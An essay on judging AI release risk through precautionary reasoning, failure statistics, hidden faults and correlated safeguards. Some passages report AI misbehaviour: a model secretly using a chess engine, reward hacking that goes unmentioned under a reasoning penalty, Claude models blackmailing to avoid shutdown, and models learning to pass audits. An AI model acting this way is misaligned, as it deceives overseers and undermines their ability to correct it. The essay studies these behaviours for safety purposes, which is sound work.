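
*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb et al., 2014) proposes a rule for actions suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to public health or the environment. Under this rule, if science has not shown with near-certainty that an action is safe, nobody should take it until the people proposing it show that it is harmless.

Taleb and his co-authors restrict the precautionary principle to extreme cases. The harm must be systemic, meaning it spreads beyond where it starts, and it must be able to end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. The possible losses must also be heavy-tailed. Otherwise they recommend ordinary risk management, which weighs costs against benefits.

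"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" exempts small-scale nuclear power from the principle because researchers have studied its risks extensively and an accident does mostly local damage. It applies the principle to genetically modified crops because they can cross-breed with wild plants, and nobody could then recall them. The paper relies heavily on probability theory, arguing that a specialist in probability can judge these crops without being a biologist, just as they can analyse roulette without knowing carpentry. But probability theory can't establish whether a modified plant could ruin the biosphere, and the principle applies only if it could.

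One argument for treating ruin differently from other harms is that small risks add up, so any genuine risk of ruin should be treated as inevitable. That conclusion is too strong if the risk falls fast enough over time, or if people will take the action only a few times.

The other reason is that ruin is permanent, so they treat its harm as infinite. Any nonzero probability multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can justify the risk.

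Critics object that this would forbid almost everything, since nearly any action could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. Taleb and his co-authors answer that people look before crossing a road, and that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everybody else. They also treat some risks as practically zero because trillions of similar events have occurred in nature without ending life on Earth. These answers work for crossing the road, but a new technology has no such record. For new technologies, the argument depends on how much evidence it takes to make a suspicion of ruin "genuine", and they give no threshold.

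Another objection is that inaction can also ruin people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that both acting and not acting carry risks, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid caution as well. Supporters of genetically modified crops argued similarly, warning of famine without them. Taleb and his co-authors compare that argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They argue that bad policy causes most hunger and that safer remedies exist.

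That reply works only if there is a safe alternative. If both options carry some chance of ruin, and ruin counts as an infinite loss, then both have the same infinite expected loss, whether the chance is 1% or 50%. To choose between them, people have to compare the probabilities, which the infinite loss was supposed to make unnecessary.

The principle allows plenty of trial and error. Taleb and his co-authors favour progress through small, local experiments because only local failures provide information. Under their conditions, a company could release a well-contained chatbot after weighing costs and benefits, but it would have to prove that a system was safe if its failure could spread worldwide and never be reversed.

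### What economists object to

Economists rarely assume that people should maximise expected money. Since the eighteenth century, many have used expected utility, where utility is a number representing how good an outcome is for the person deciding. The person chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Money usually has diminishing returns, meaning that an extra dollar adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one. The theory already accounts for ruin, because the decision-maker can give it as low a utility as they think it deserves.

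The economist Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, points out that someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would already refuse to stake everything on Peters's coin, because the average change in the logarithm is about −0.053 a round, even though the logarithm of the average is positive. Farmer attributes this gap to Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, and argues that it has nothing to do with ergodicity. Farmer also recommends Kelly's smaller stakes. At one toss every 30 seconds, as in Farmer's example, the median Kelly gambler would turn $100 into about $50,000 in a little over eight hours.

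Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reject Peters's claim that expected utility theory implicitly assumes ergodicity in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*. People can weigh the possible outcomes of a one-off decision by their probabilities without expecting to receive the average or having any view about what would happen if they repeated the decision.

A time average also doesn't determine what anyone should want. Paul Samuelson explained why in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011). He accepted that the growth-maximising strategy is "virtually certain" to leave an investor richer than other strategies in a long enough sequence, but argued that this doesn't make it the best strategy for that investor, because the rare cases where it does worse may matter enough to outweigh the common ones where it does better. Ziemba defends Kelly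 investing in practice but agrees with Samuelson on the theory.

Doctor and colleagues give an extreme example. Someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. In each round, process B has a 99.99% chance of multiplying wealth by 10, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^−200,000, which leaves almost nothing. Process B gives a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, but its average growth rate is worse than process A's because the logarithm of 10^−200,000 is hugely negative. A strict growth maximiser would therefore choose process A.

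If the worst outcome is exactly zero, its logarithm is minus infinity. A logarithmic rule therefore rejects any nonzero chance of total ruin, even one in a trillion, whatever the benefit. Like the argument that treats ruin as infinitely bad, it also can't rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin.

The logarithmic rule, which maximises long-run growth, isn't always the cautious choice. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares it with expected utility for an investor who divides money between a risky asset and a safe one. Let e be the expected extra return on the risky asset and σ its volatility. An investor who maximises growth puts a share e/σ² of their wealth into the risky asset. One who maximises expected utility, for a standard family of utility functions, puts in e/(γσ²), where γ measures aversion to risk. The two shares are equal only when γ is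 1, the logarithmic case. With an extra return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, the growth maximiser would borrow money to invest 150% of their wealth, while an investor with a γ of 3 would invest half of theirs.

More harshly, Toda argues that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions to count as science. For instance, it gives no clear answer to the ordinary question of how much to spend and save over a lifetime.

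### Peters's reply

Peters agreed early on that his rule matches logarithmic utility for multiplicative gambles. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, he objected that people can otherwise choose any utility function and so justify reckless behaviour. For example, a person who values money in proportion to its amount will accept Peters's coin every time. Peters and Adamou argue that this person maximises an average across imagined worlds, only one of which will happen, and will almost certainly lose nearly everything over time.

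Peters and Adamou also describe when the two theories lead to the same choices. They look for a transformation of wealth whose growth rate has the same time average and ensemble average. The transformation is wealth itself for additive gambles and the logarithm of wealth for multiplicative ones. If someone's utility function matches the transformation for the gamble they face, maximising expected utility also maximises long-run growth.

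This predicts that people should become more cautious when gambles switch from additive to multiplicative. David Meder and colleagues tested the prediction by giving the same people both kinds. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), they report that people's choices shifted from roughly linear to roughly logarithmic utility, as Peters had predicted. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version, argued that people could have become more cautious for reasons unrelated to long-run growth. Participants were paid only at the end, based on ten randomly chosen rounds, and multiplicative gambles are harder to assess.

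Matthew Ford and John Kay argue in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that ergodicity economics is traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. Oliver Hulme, Peters and nine colleagues replied in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches”* (2023) that laboratory experiments have confirmed predictions of ergodicity economics that differ from those of expected utility theory.

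The experiments show how people behave, so they can't settle how anyone should choose. Much of the disagreement about how to choose is over how long the sequence lasts. Peters and Adamou define their criterion for the long run, in which process B would eventually hit its disaster. Doctor and colleagues stop after three rounds, when the disaster probably hasn't happened yet. Both calculations are correct, and someone deciding about AI has to ask how many more releases will carry the same risk.

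### When an expected-utility maximiser stops

The two camps can still reach similar decisions about a long sequence. Suppose each step multiplies value x by g, with a probability p of ruin. Set the utility of ruin, u(0), at zero. An expected-utility maximiser takes the gamble when (1 − p) u(gx) is greater than u(x), which is the same as

p < (u(gx) − u(x)) / u(gx)

The right-hand side is the utility that a successful step adds, as a share of the person's total utility after that step. The chance of ruin has to be smaller than that share.

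Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that a person will stop gambling. If utility is the square root of value, each round of the 1.1-or-0 gamble multiplies expected utility by 0.99 × √1.1, or about 1.038. This factor is above 1 at any level of wealth, so the person keeps playing until they are ruined. Peters's worry about reckless utility functions is justified here.

The result is different if utility has an upper limit. Each success then adds less and less, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and eventually drops below any fixed p. A simple example is u(x) = x/(x + K), where K is the value at which utility reaches half of its maximum. Putting this into the condition gives

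x < K ((1 − p)g − 1) / (pg)

For the 1.1-or-0 gamble, the person stops once x reaches about 8.1K. Planning further ahead doesn't change this stopping point, because every later gamble would be a bad one too. The table shows what happens to someone who starts at K.

| Ruin probability per step | Stops when value reaches | Successful steps before stopping | Chance of ruin on the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
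| 5% | 0.8K | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 8.1K | 22 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 90K | 48 | 4.7% |

Neither this person nor a logarithmic growth maximiser would keep gambling forever. But the growth maximiser refuses even the first gamble, while this person takes the early ones, accepting a 20% chance of ruin to become about eight times better off. Samuelson similarly found that when utility is bounded, the best strategy is usually riskier than the growth-maximising one at low wealth and safer at high wealth.

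A 20% chance of ruin might be reasonable for a start-up with little to lose, but humanity has far more at stake. The condition on p shows how much this matters, even without diminishing returns. If a release would make a firm 10% more valuable, owners who care only about expected value should accept up to about a 9% chance of bankruptcy. The same release might add one part in 10,000 to the value of everything humanity has and can hope for. That would justify at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it all, beyond whatever risk humanity would run without the release.

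## What does a falling number of observed failures prove?

Developers have to infer the probability of ruin at the next step from the failures they see, and they usually take a drop in those failures as a sign of progress. For example, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

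A falling number of observed failures may mean that the models fail less often. It may also mean that the testers examined too few cases to catch the remaining failures, or that the failures have become harder to see.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a developer has made n releases without a serious failure, and each release had the same probability p of one, independently of the others. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how high p could be before the record would be surprising, and they usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

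n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

After 50 clean releases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6% per release. At that rate, the next 50 releases would have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean releases. A developer who wanted to keep the total risk over the next 50 releases below 1% would need a failure rate of about 0.02% per release, and showing that from the record alone would take 15,000 clean releases.

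The true rate could be far below the limit. To estimate it, one has to assume how likely each value of p was before the record began. Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic approach treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. On that assumption, the chance of a failure in the next release after 50 clean ones is 1/52, or about 2%. The chance that the next 50 will all be clean is 51/101, barely better than even. So a clean record alone is weak evidence that a much longer run of releases will also be clean.

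Many tests of AI systems use far fewer than 50 trials. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to play chess in a test of its "ability". The model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition explaining that the test was of the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. The definition clearly made a difference, but five games without cheating are compatible with a cheating rate of up to 45% (the 3/n approximation is too rough for so few trials). The result also concerns a single stated rule, so it doesn't show how the model treats unstated ones.

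### How long a test has to be

Engineers who build safety-critical software have known about this problem for decades. A common requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

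Testing cannot confirm that a system meets such a target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Fixing each fault as it appears still takes too long to reach very high reliability. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six repairs. Even if progress continued at that pace, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

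Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because engineers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so removing each later one improves reliability by less. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure. This was an increase of about 3.6 times, while total testing increased nearly 12 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

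A fault that appears on a single machine about once every 5,000 years hardly matters to someone who owns one machine, but if a million machines run the software, it appears about 200 times a year.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one than the fault it removed. According to Littlewood and Strigini, testing can rule this out only if the repaired program runs for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Strictly speaking, testers therefore have to collect some of the evidence again after every fix.

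Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the United States resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars killed people at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

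AI developers can collect some kinds of evidence much faster, because they can run a model in a huge number of conversations at once. If three billion conversations pass without a certain failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in a billion on its rate per conversation. But that works only if something checks every conversation for the failure and the conversations are independent trials. If a flaw affects every copy of a model on the same day, each release counts as one trial, however many conversations it handles. Putting the rate of such flaws below one in 1,000 releases would take 3,000 major releases without one, and no developer has made that many.

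### What survivors can infer from surviving

These statistics rely on somebody being around to record a failure. Every AI company still in business will find no bankruptcy in its own history, and every civilisation that studies its past will find no extinction there, whether the risk was high or low.

In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record the "anthropic shadow". Suppose a certain kind of asteroid impact had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and our ancestors would have had a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no impact, 5 have an impact with survivors, and 45 have an impact with no survivors. Observers exist in 55 of these histories, and only 5 of those, or 9%, include an impact. Observers who treated their past as an ordinary sample would therefore tend to underestimate the danger.

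In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this does not bias our estimates. A high risk would have made us less likely to be here, so the fact that we are here is evidence about the risk and belongs in the calculation.

The estimated risk of ruin can depend heavily on whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose the chance of ruin at each step is either 0.1% or 5%, and both seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving 50 steps is about 95% at the lower risk and 8% at the higher one. Someone who counts survival as evidence should now put the chance of the higher risk at about 7.5%, which makes the estimated chance of ruin at the next step about 0.5%. Someone who takes survival for granted, because only survivors can ask the question, stays at 50% and estimates the chance of ruin at the next step at about 2.6%.

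Thomas's argument is stronger when we follow a single case from its beginning. If a firm might well have failed and did not, its survival is evidence about the firm. Survivor selection is a serious problem when someone chooses cases from among the survivors. An analyst who studies the 10 survivors of 100 AI start-ups will find no bankruptcies, but can correct the mistake by counting all 100. We can't make the same correction for humanity because nobody has a list of civilisations.

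Even on Thomas's view, survival is weak evidence about small risks. The chance of surviving 50 steps is 95% if the risk per step is 0.1% and 99.5% if it is 0.01%, so surviving them hardly helps to tell the two apart. The difference matters a great deal to anyone planning thousands more steps.

### Do small failures predict large ones?

Safety managers can look for more evidence in less severe failures, which are more common and which people usually survive. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. If a fixed ratio like this held everywhere, safety managers could measure the risk of a disaster by counting minor accidents.

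Some evidence links less serious injuries to deaths. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied 13 years of records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that sites with more of these injuries were more likely to have a death.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but had no good way to warn TWA's. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system for reporting such incidents.

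Other evidence suggests that the number of minor failures can be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries, which gave them a false picture of the danger. And when Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared American airlines in 2000, they found that those with more nonfatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths.

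These findings are easier to reconcile when we compare the causes of the failures. The United crew's near miss and the TWA crash had the same cause, so the near miss was a good warning of the crash. Slips and falls at a refinery have little to do with whether a tower overfills with flammable liquid. A count of incidents also depends on how willing people are to report them, and a careful airline may well report more. So a falling number of small failures is evidence about large ones only if they share causes and reporting has stayed the same.

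People can also misread a near miss as reassurance. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew. That record was compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several missions before Challenger's last. On one of them it eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that nobody had designed the seals to erode at all. The damage meant that engineers didn't understand how the seals behaved, so they couldn't know that the erosion would stop at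 a third next time.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Researchers can measure near misses far more precisely in language models. A model's answers vary at random, so a question that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one once in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a dangerous answer the question's elicitation probability. A test that records only whether each answer was safe discards this information.

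Most of the danger usually comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast how much worse. They convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q does. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the top scores should follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that only one question in n exceeds, then for large n

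Q(n) ≈ A + B ln n

The researchers find A and B by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small test. They then extend the line to the size of the planned deployment and convert the result back into a probability.

In one set of experiments, researchers asked models for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, they did so 72% of the time. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The approach also worked reasonably well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, though a model's answers may not match what it would do.

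Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one dangerous answer in a whole deployment. They multiply the chances that each answer is safe, as the survival formula does for steps, and subtract the result from one. The chance of at least one dangerous answer can be high even if no single question is likely to get one.

This improves on the rule of three because testers can learn about a failure before it happens. But the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test, while popular models handle billions of questions a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment questions from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail. Each new model needs new measurements, and the method depends on recognising a dangerous answer when it appears.

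### Fixes that hide failures

The researcher John Wentworth thinks that ordinary methods of fixing AI systems will make failures harder to recognise. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he describes a software executive who worries about the number of error messages on a dashboard and pays developers to reduce it. The developers fix some bugs, but they also remove code that reports errors, so the program fails silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as many problems as before, and over time they have more because nobody at the company can see what to fix.

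Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works in the same way. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn higher ratings. This training discourages mistakes that the raters notice, but not the kinds they consistently overlook, so it rewards any change that turns a noticeable mistake into one they overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't intelligent and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Wentworth considers RLHF uniquely bad among alignment methods because it damages the process that developers rely on to find problems.

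Companies have always given their employees reasons to hide problems. Wentworth argues that hidden problems often come to light only in a disaster, and that civilisation has survived because twentieth-century technology made it hard for any disaster to kill everyone.

He argues more broadly that research should focus on cases where trial and error fails, because if developers can see and fix the problems of advanced AI, humanity will probably survive anyway. Trial and error might fail because problems are hidden, because nobody thinks to look for the right problem, or because the problem takes decades to appear, as the harm from leaded petrol did.

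One objection to Wentworth's argument is that trial and error can partly work, whereas he mostly sorts possible futures into those where it works and those where it fails. A round of training may repair most of the faults it targets and hide a few, and developers can improve their detection methods at the same time. The risk then depends on how many faults each round hides, how dangerous they are, and how quickly somebody finds them.

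### A model of hidden faults

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system starts with 80 visible faults and 20 hidden ones. In each round, developers work on half of the visible faults. They repair nine tenths of these, and the rest become hidden.

| Round | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Total | Hidden share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 64 | 38% |
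| 2 | 20 | 26 | 46 | 57% |
| 3 | 10 | 27 | 37 | 73% |
| 4 | 5 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 85% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 27.75 | 30.25 | 92% |

After five rounds, visible faults are down 97% and hidden faults are up 39%. The total has fallen by 70%, so the developers have made real progress, but anyone who judged the system by its visible faults would greatly overestimate that progress.

Whether the system has become safer depends on how dangerous a hidden fault is compared with a visible one. If the developers repair nine of every ten visible faults and hide the other, they reduce the overall danger when a hidden fault is less than ten times as dangerous as a visible one, and increase it when a hidden fault is more than ten times as dangerous. More generally, if they hide a share h of the faults, the break-even ratio is 1/h.

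Hidden faults could plausibly be much more dangerous than visible ones, because nobody builds safeguards against a fault they don't know about, and it stays in place as the system spreads. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that some hidden failures also weaken people's ability to correct errors. After many good experiences with a system, users may check its work less than they should, and severe failures may be too rare to make them careful again. Their perspective article does not measure how common this is. In the extreme case where all visible faults are survivable and only hidden ones can cause ruin, the five rounds have raised the risk of ruin by 39%.

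The result changes if developers also search for hidden faults. Suppose that in every round an audit finds a tenth of the faults hidden at the start of the round, and the developers repair them properly. The number of hidden faults rises from 20 to 22 in the first round, but falls to about 17 by the fifth. Even a fairly weak audit is enough here, because by then there are few visible faults left that could become hidden.

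### What happened in training

There is now some evidence about how real training behaves. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut the developers didn't intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

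During the run, features of the model's solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who watched only those words would have thought that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

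In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The case closely resembles Wentworth's dashboard and supports OpenAI's policy of not supervising its models' written reasoning. However, it was one small run, and Google did not use it to make any released model. It shows what happens when training puts pressure on the signal that people use for monitoring, but it is weaker evidence about training that targets the behaviour itself.

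Anthropic tested that second kind of training. In earlier experiments, its Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of behaviour with honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to act unethically in pursuit of a goal. They then tried to fix the behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on tens of thousands of similar situations.

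Training on examples in which the model simply didn't misbehave reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. But separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, did not show a matching improvement. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

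This experiment doesn't show that the training turned visible faults into hidden ones, as Google's penalty seems to have done. The faults outside the test may have remained unchanged. But the training made the test a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training worked more broadly when it used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These conversations looked very different from the honeypots, but training on them lowered the honeypot rate just as far with about 1/28 of the data. The resulting model also did best in the wider audit. Training had a similar effect when it combined stories about AIs acting well with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

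A fall in a test score is therefore much better evidence of safety when nothing in the training resembled the test. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on artificial honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Kutasov and colleagues also accept that a score of zero applies only to the situations they tested, and that their audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in others.

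### Bowman's bumpers

The most direct case that repeated fixing can still end in a safe system is *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. It compares the approach to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model, audit it in many ways, and look for the cause of any warning sign. They would then go back to a point before the problem arose and train again. Once the audits turned up no more warning signs, they would release the model gradually and keep watching it. If the same problem kept coming back, they would change their plans and try to explain why alignment was proving so hard.

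Several features of this plan address the worry about hidden faults. The audits test a model's behaviour and also try to read its internal workings, so a model that behaved well in the tests might still fail the audit. Developers are meant to fix the cause of a warning sign, not just make the sign disappear. They also return to an earlier point in training, which discards the flawed model instead of teaching it to look better.

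Bowman's hypothesis is that the warning signs should stop after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that reaches this point should very probably be aligned. Bowman is not certain of either claim. The essay's main evidence was that, as of 2025, researchers had found essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The following year, OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running model, though more thorough tests might have found them. Monitoring after release caught them instead, as Bowman's second line of defence is meant to do.

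The second part of the hypothesis depends heavily on how often training goes wrong. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, and the audits catch 99% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. Developers would need about two attempts on average, and a model that passed would have about a 1% chance of being misaligned. With the same audits but only a 5% chance of success per attempt, they would need about 17 attempts, and the model that passed would have a 16% chance of being misaligned. A developer who has needed many attempts should therefore trust the final result less.

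That calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. But developers change the training in response to what the audits found, which gradually favours misaligned models that the audits can't catch. If this reduced the catch rate from 99% to 80%, a model that passed would have a 17% chance of being misaligned, even if half of all attempts produced an aligned model.

Bowman calls this selection pressure one of the plan's main weaknesses. Developers with excellent versions of all the proposed audits might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the audits much, but with only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. Bowman therefore recommends adding new audits late in the process if many rounds are needed. Having many audits also helps less if they miss the same problems.

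To test the audits, Bowman proposes that researchers deliberately build misaligned models and try to get them to pass. If one passes, the audits need improvement. If none does, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers will have tried only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

The plan is also meant for AI systems at roughly the level of human experts. Bowman expects both parts of the hypothesis to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people, since current training methods may no longer align them and they may find ways past the audits that no human tester would think of. In that case, developers could not tell from a run of clean audits alone whether a model is aligned or has learned to pass.

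## What changes when systems fail together?

Bowman's plan relies on many audits, but they protect a developer poorly if they all miss the same fault. Copies of a model raise a similar problem. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems or safeguards fail together because they share a cause. Such failures make the worst outcome more likely and take away the smaller failures that developers learn from.

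### A thousand copies

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any given month. The average is one failure a month whether or not the copies fail independently, but how much the number varies from month to month depends heavily on whether they do.

| In one month | Copies fail independently | Copies all fail together or not at all |
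| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10^3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the copies fail independently, the developer can study a failure most months while nearly all the other copies keep working. If they fail together, the developer will wait 83 years on average for the first failure, and it will affect every copy. A health service that runs a thousand clinics can average its risk across them only if the copies fail independently.

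Real copies fall somewhere in between, partly because copies that share a fault don't always show it at the same moment. If a chatbot confuses two units, every copy does, but the error causes harm only when somebody asks about a dose, so a report can arrive before most users have met the problem. A fault triggered by a date or an update affects every copy at once. At the extreme, many AI systems might seek power at the same time, a possibility the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the damage from a shared weakness also depends on the safeguards in each place.

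Statisticians can estimate how many independent trials a group of copies is worth. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two copies, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the copies always fail together. For estimating a failure rate, n copies are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. A million copies are therefore worth about 100 independent trials if the correlation is 0.01, and only two if it is 0.5.

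*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of one language model bet on the answers to 50 questions. Together, the copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%). In separate runs, the correlation was 0.59 between copies of one model and 0.83 between copies of another. At either level of correlation, a million copies would be worth fewer than two independent ones. But these copies all answered the same questions, and copies that handle different requests would probably fail together less often.

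### Safeguards that share a weakness

Engineers at nuclear plants found early on that backup equipment sometimes failed along with the equipment it was backing up. The beta-factor model, which dates from 1974, is a simple way to estimate how often this happens. It divides a component's failures into a share β that comes from common causes and a share 1 − β that comes from causes specific to that component. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) traces the model's history.

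Suppose each safeguard fails with probability q, and a common cause disables all of them. The chance that all n safeguards fail is then approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, both fail together about 0.108% of the time (0.1% from shared failures plus 0.0081% from separate failures that coincide). If the safeguards were independent, both would fail together 0.01% of the time, so sharing a tenth of the failures makes joint failure about 11 times as likely.

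| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

The second safeguard helps a lot, but the third and fourth add almost nothing because they can't reduce the shared part, βq. Suppose each release tests the safeguards once, and ruin follows if they all fail. A developer who had three safeguards and assumed they failed independently would expect the chance of ruin to reach one half after about 693,000 releases. With a tenth of each safeguard's failures shared, it reaches one half after 693. To do better, the developer has to lower β or make each safeguard more reliable.

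Govardhan Rao and colleagues note that the beta-factor model predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in systems with many backups. Some common causes disable only two of four components, and later versions of the model allow for that. Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, or from checklists that ask how similar the components are and how well they are separated. AI developers have no comparable records for their safeguards.

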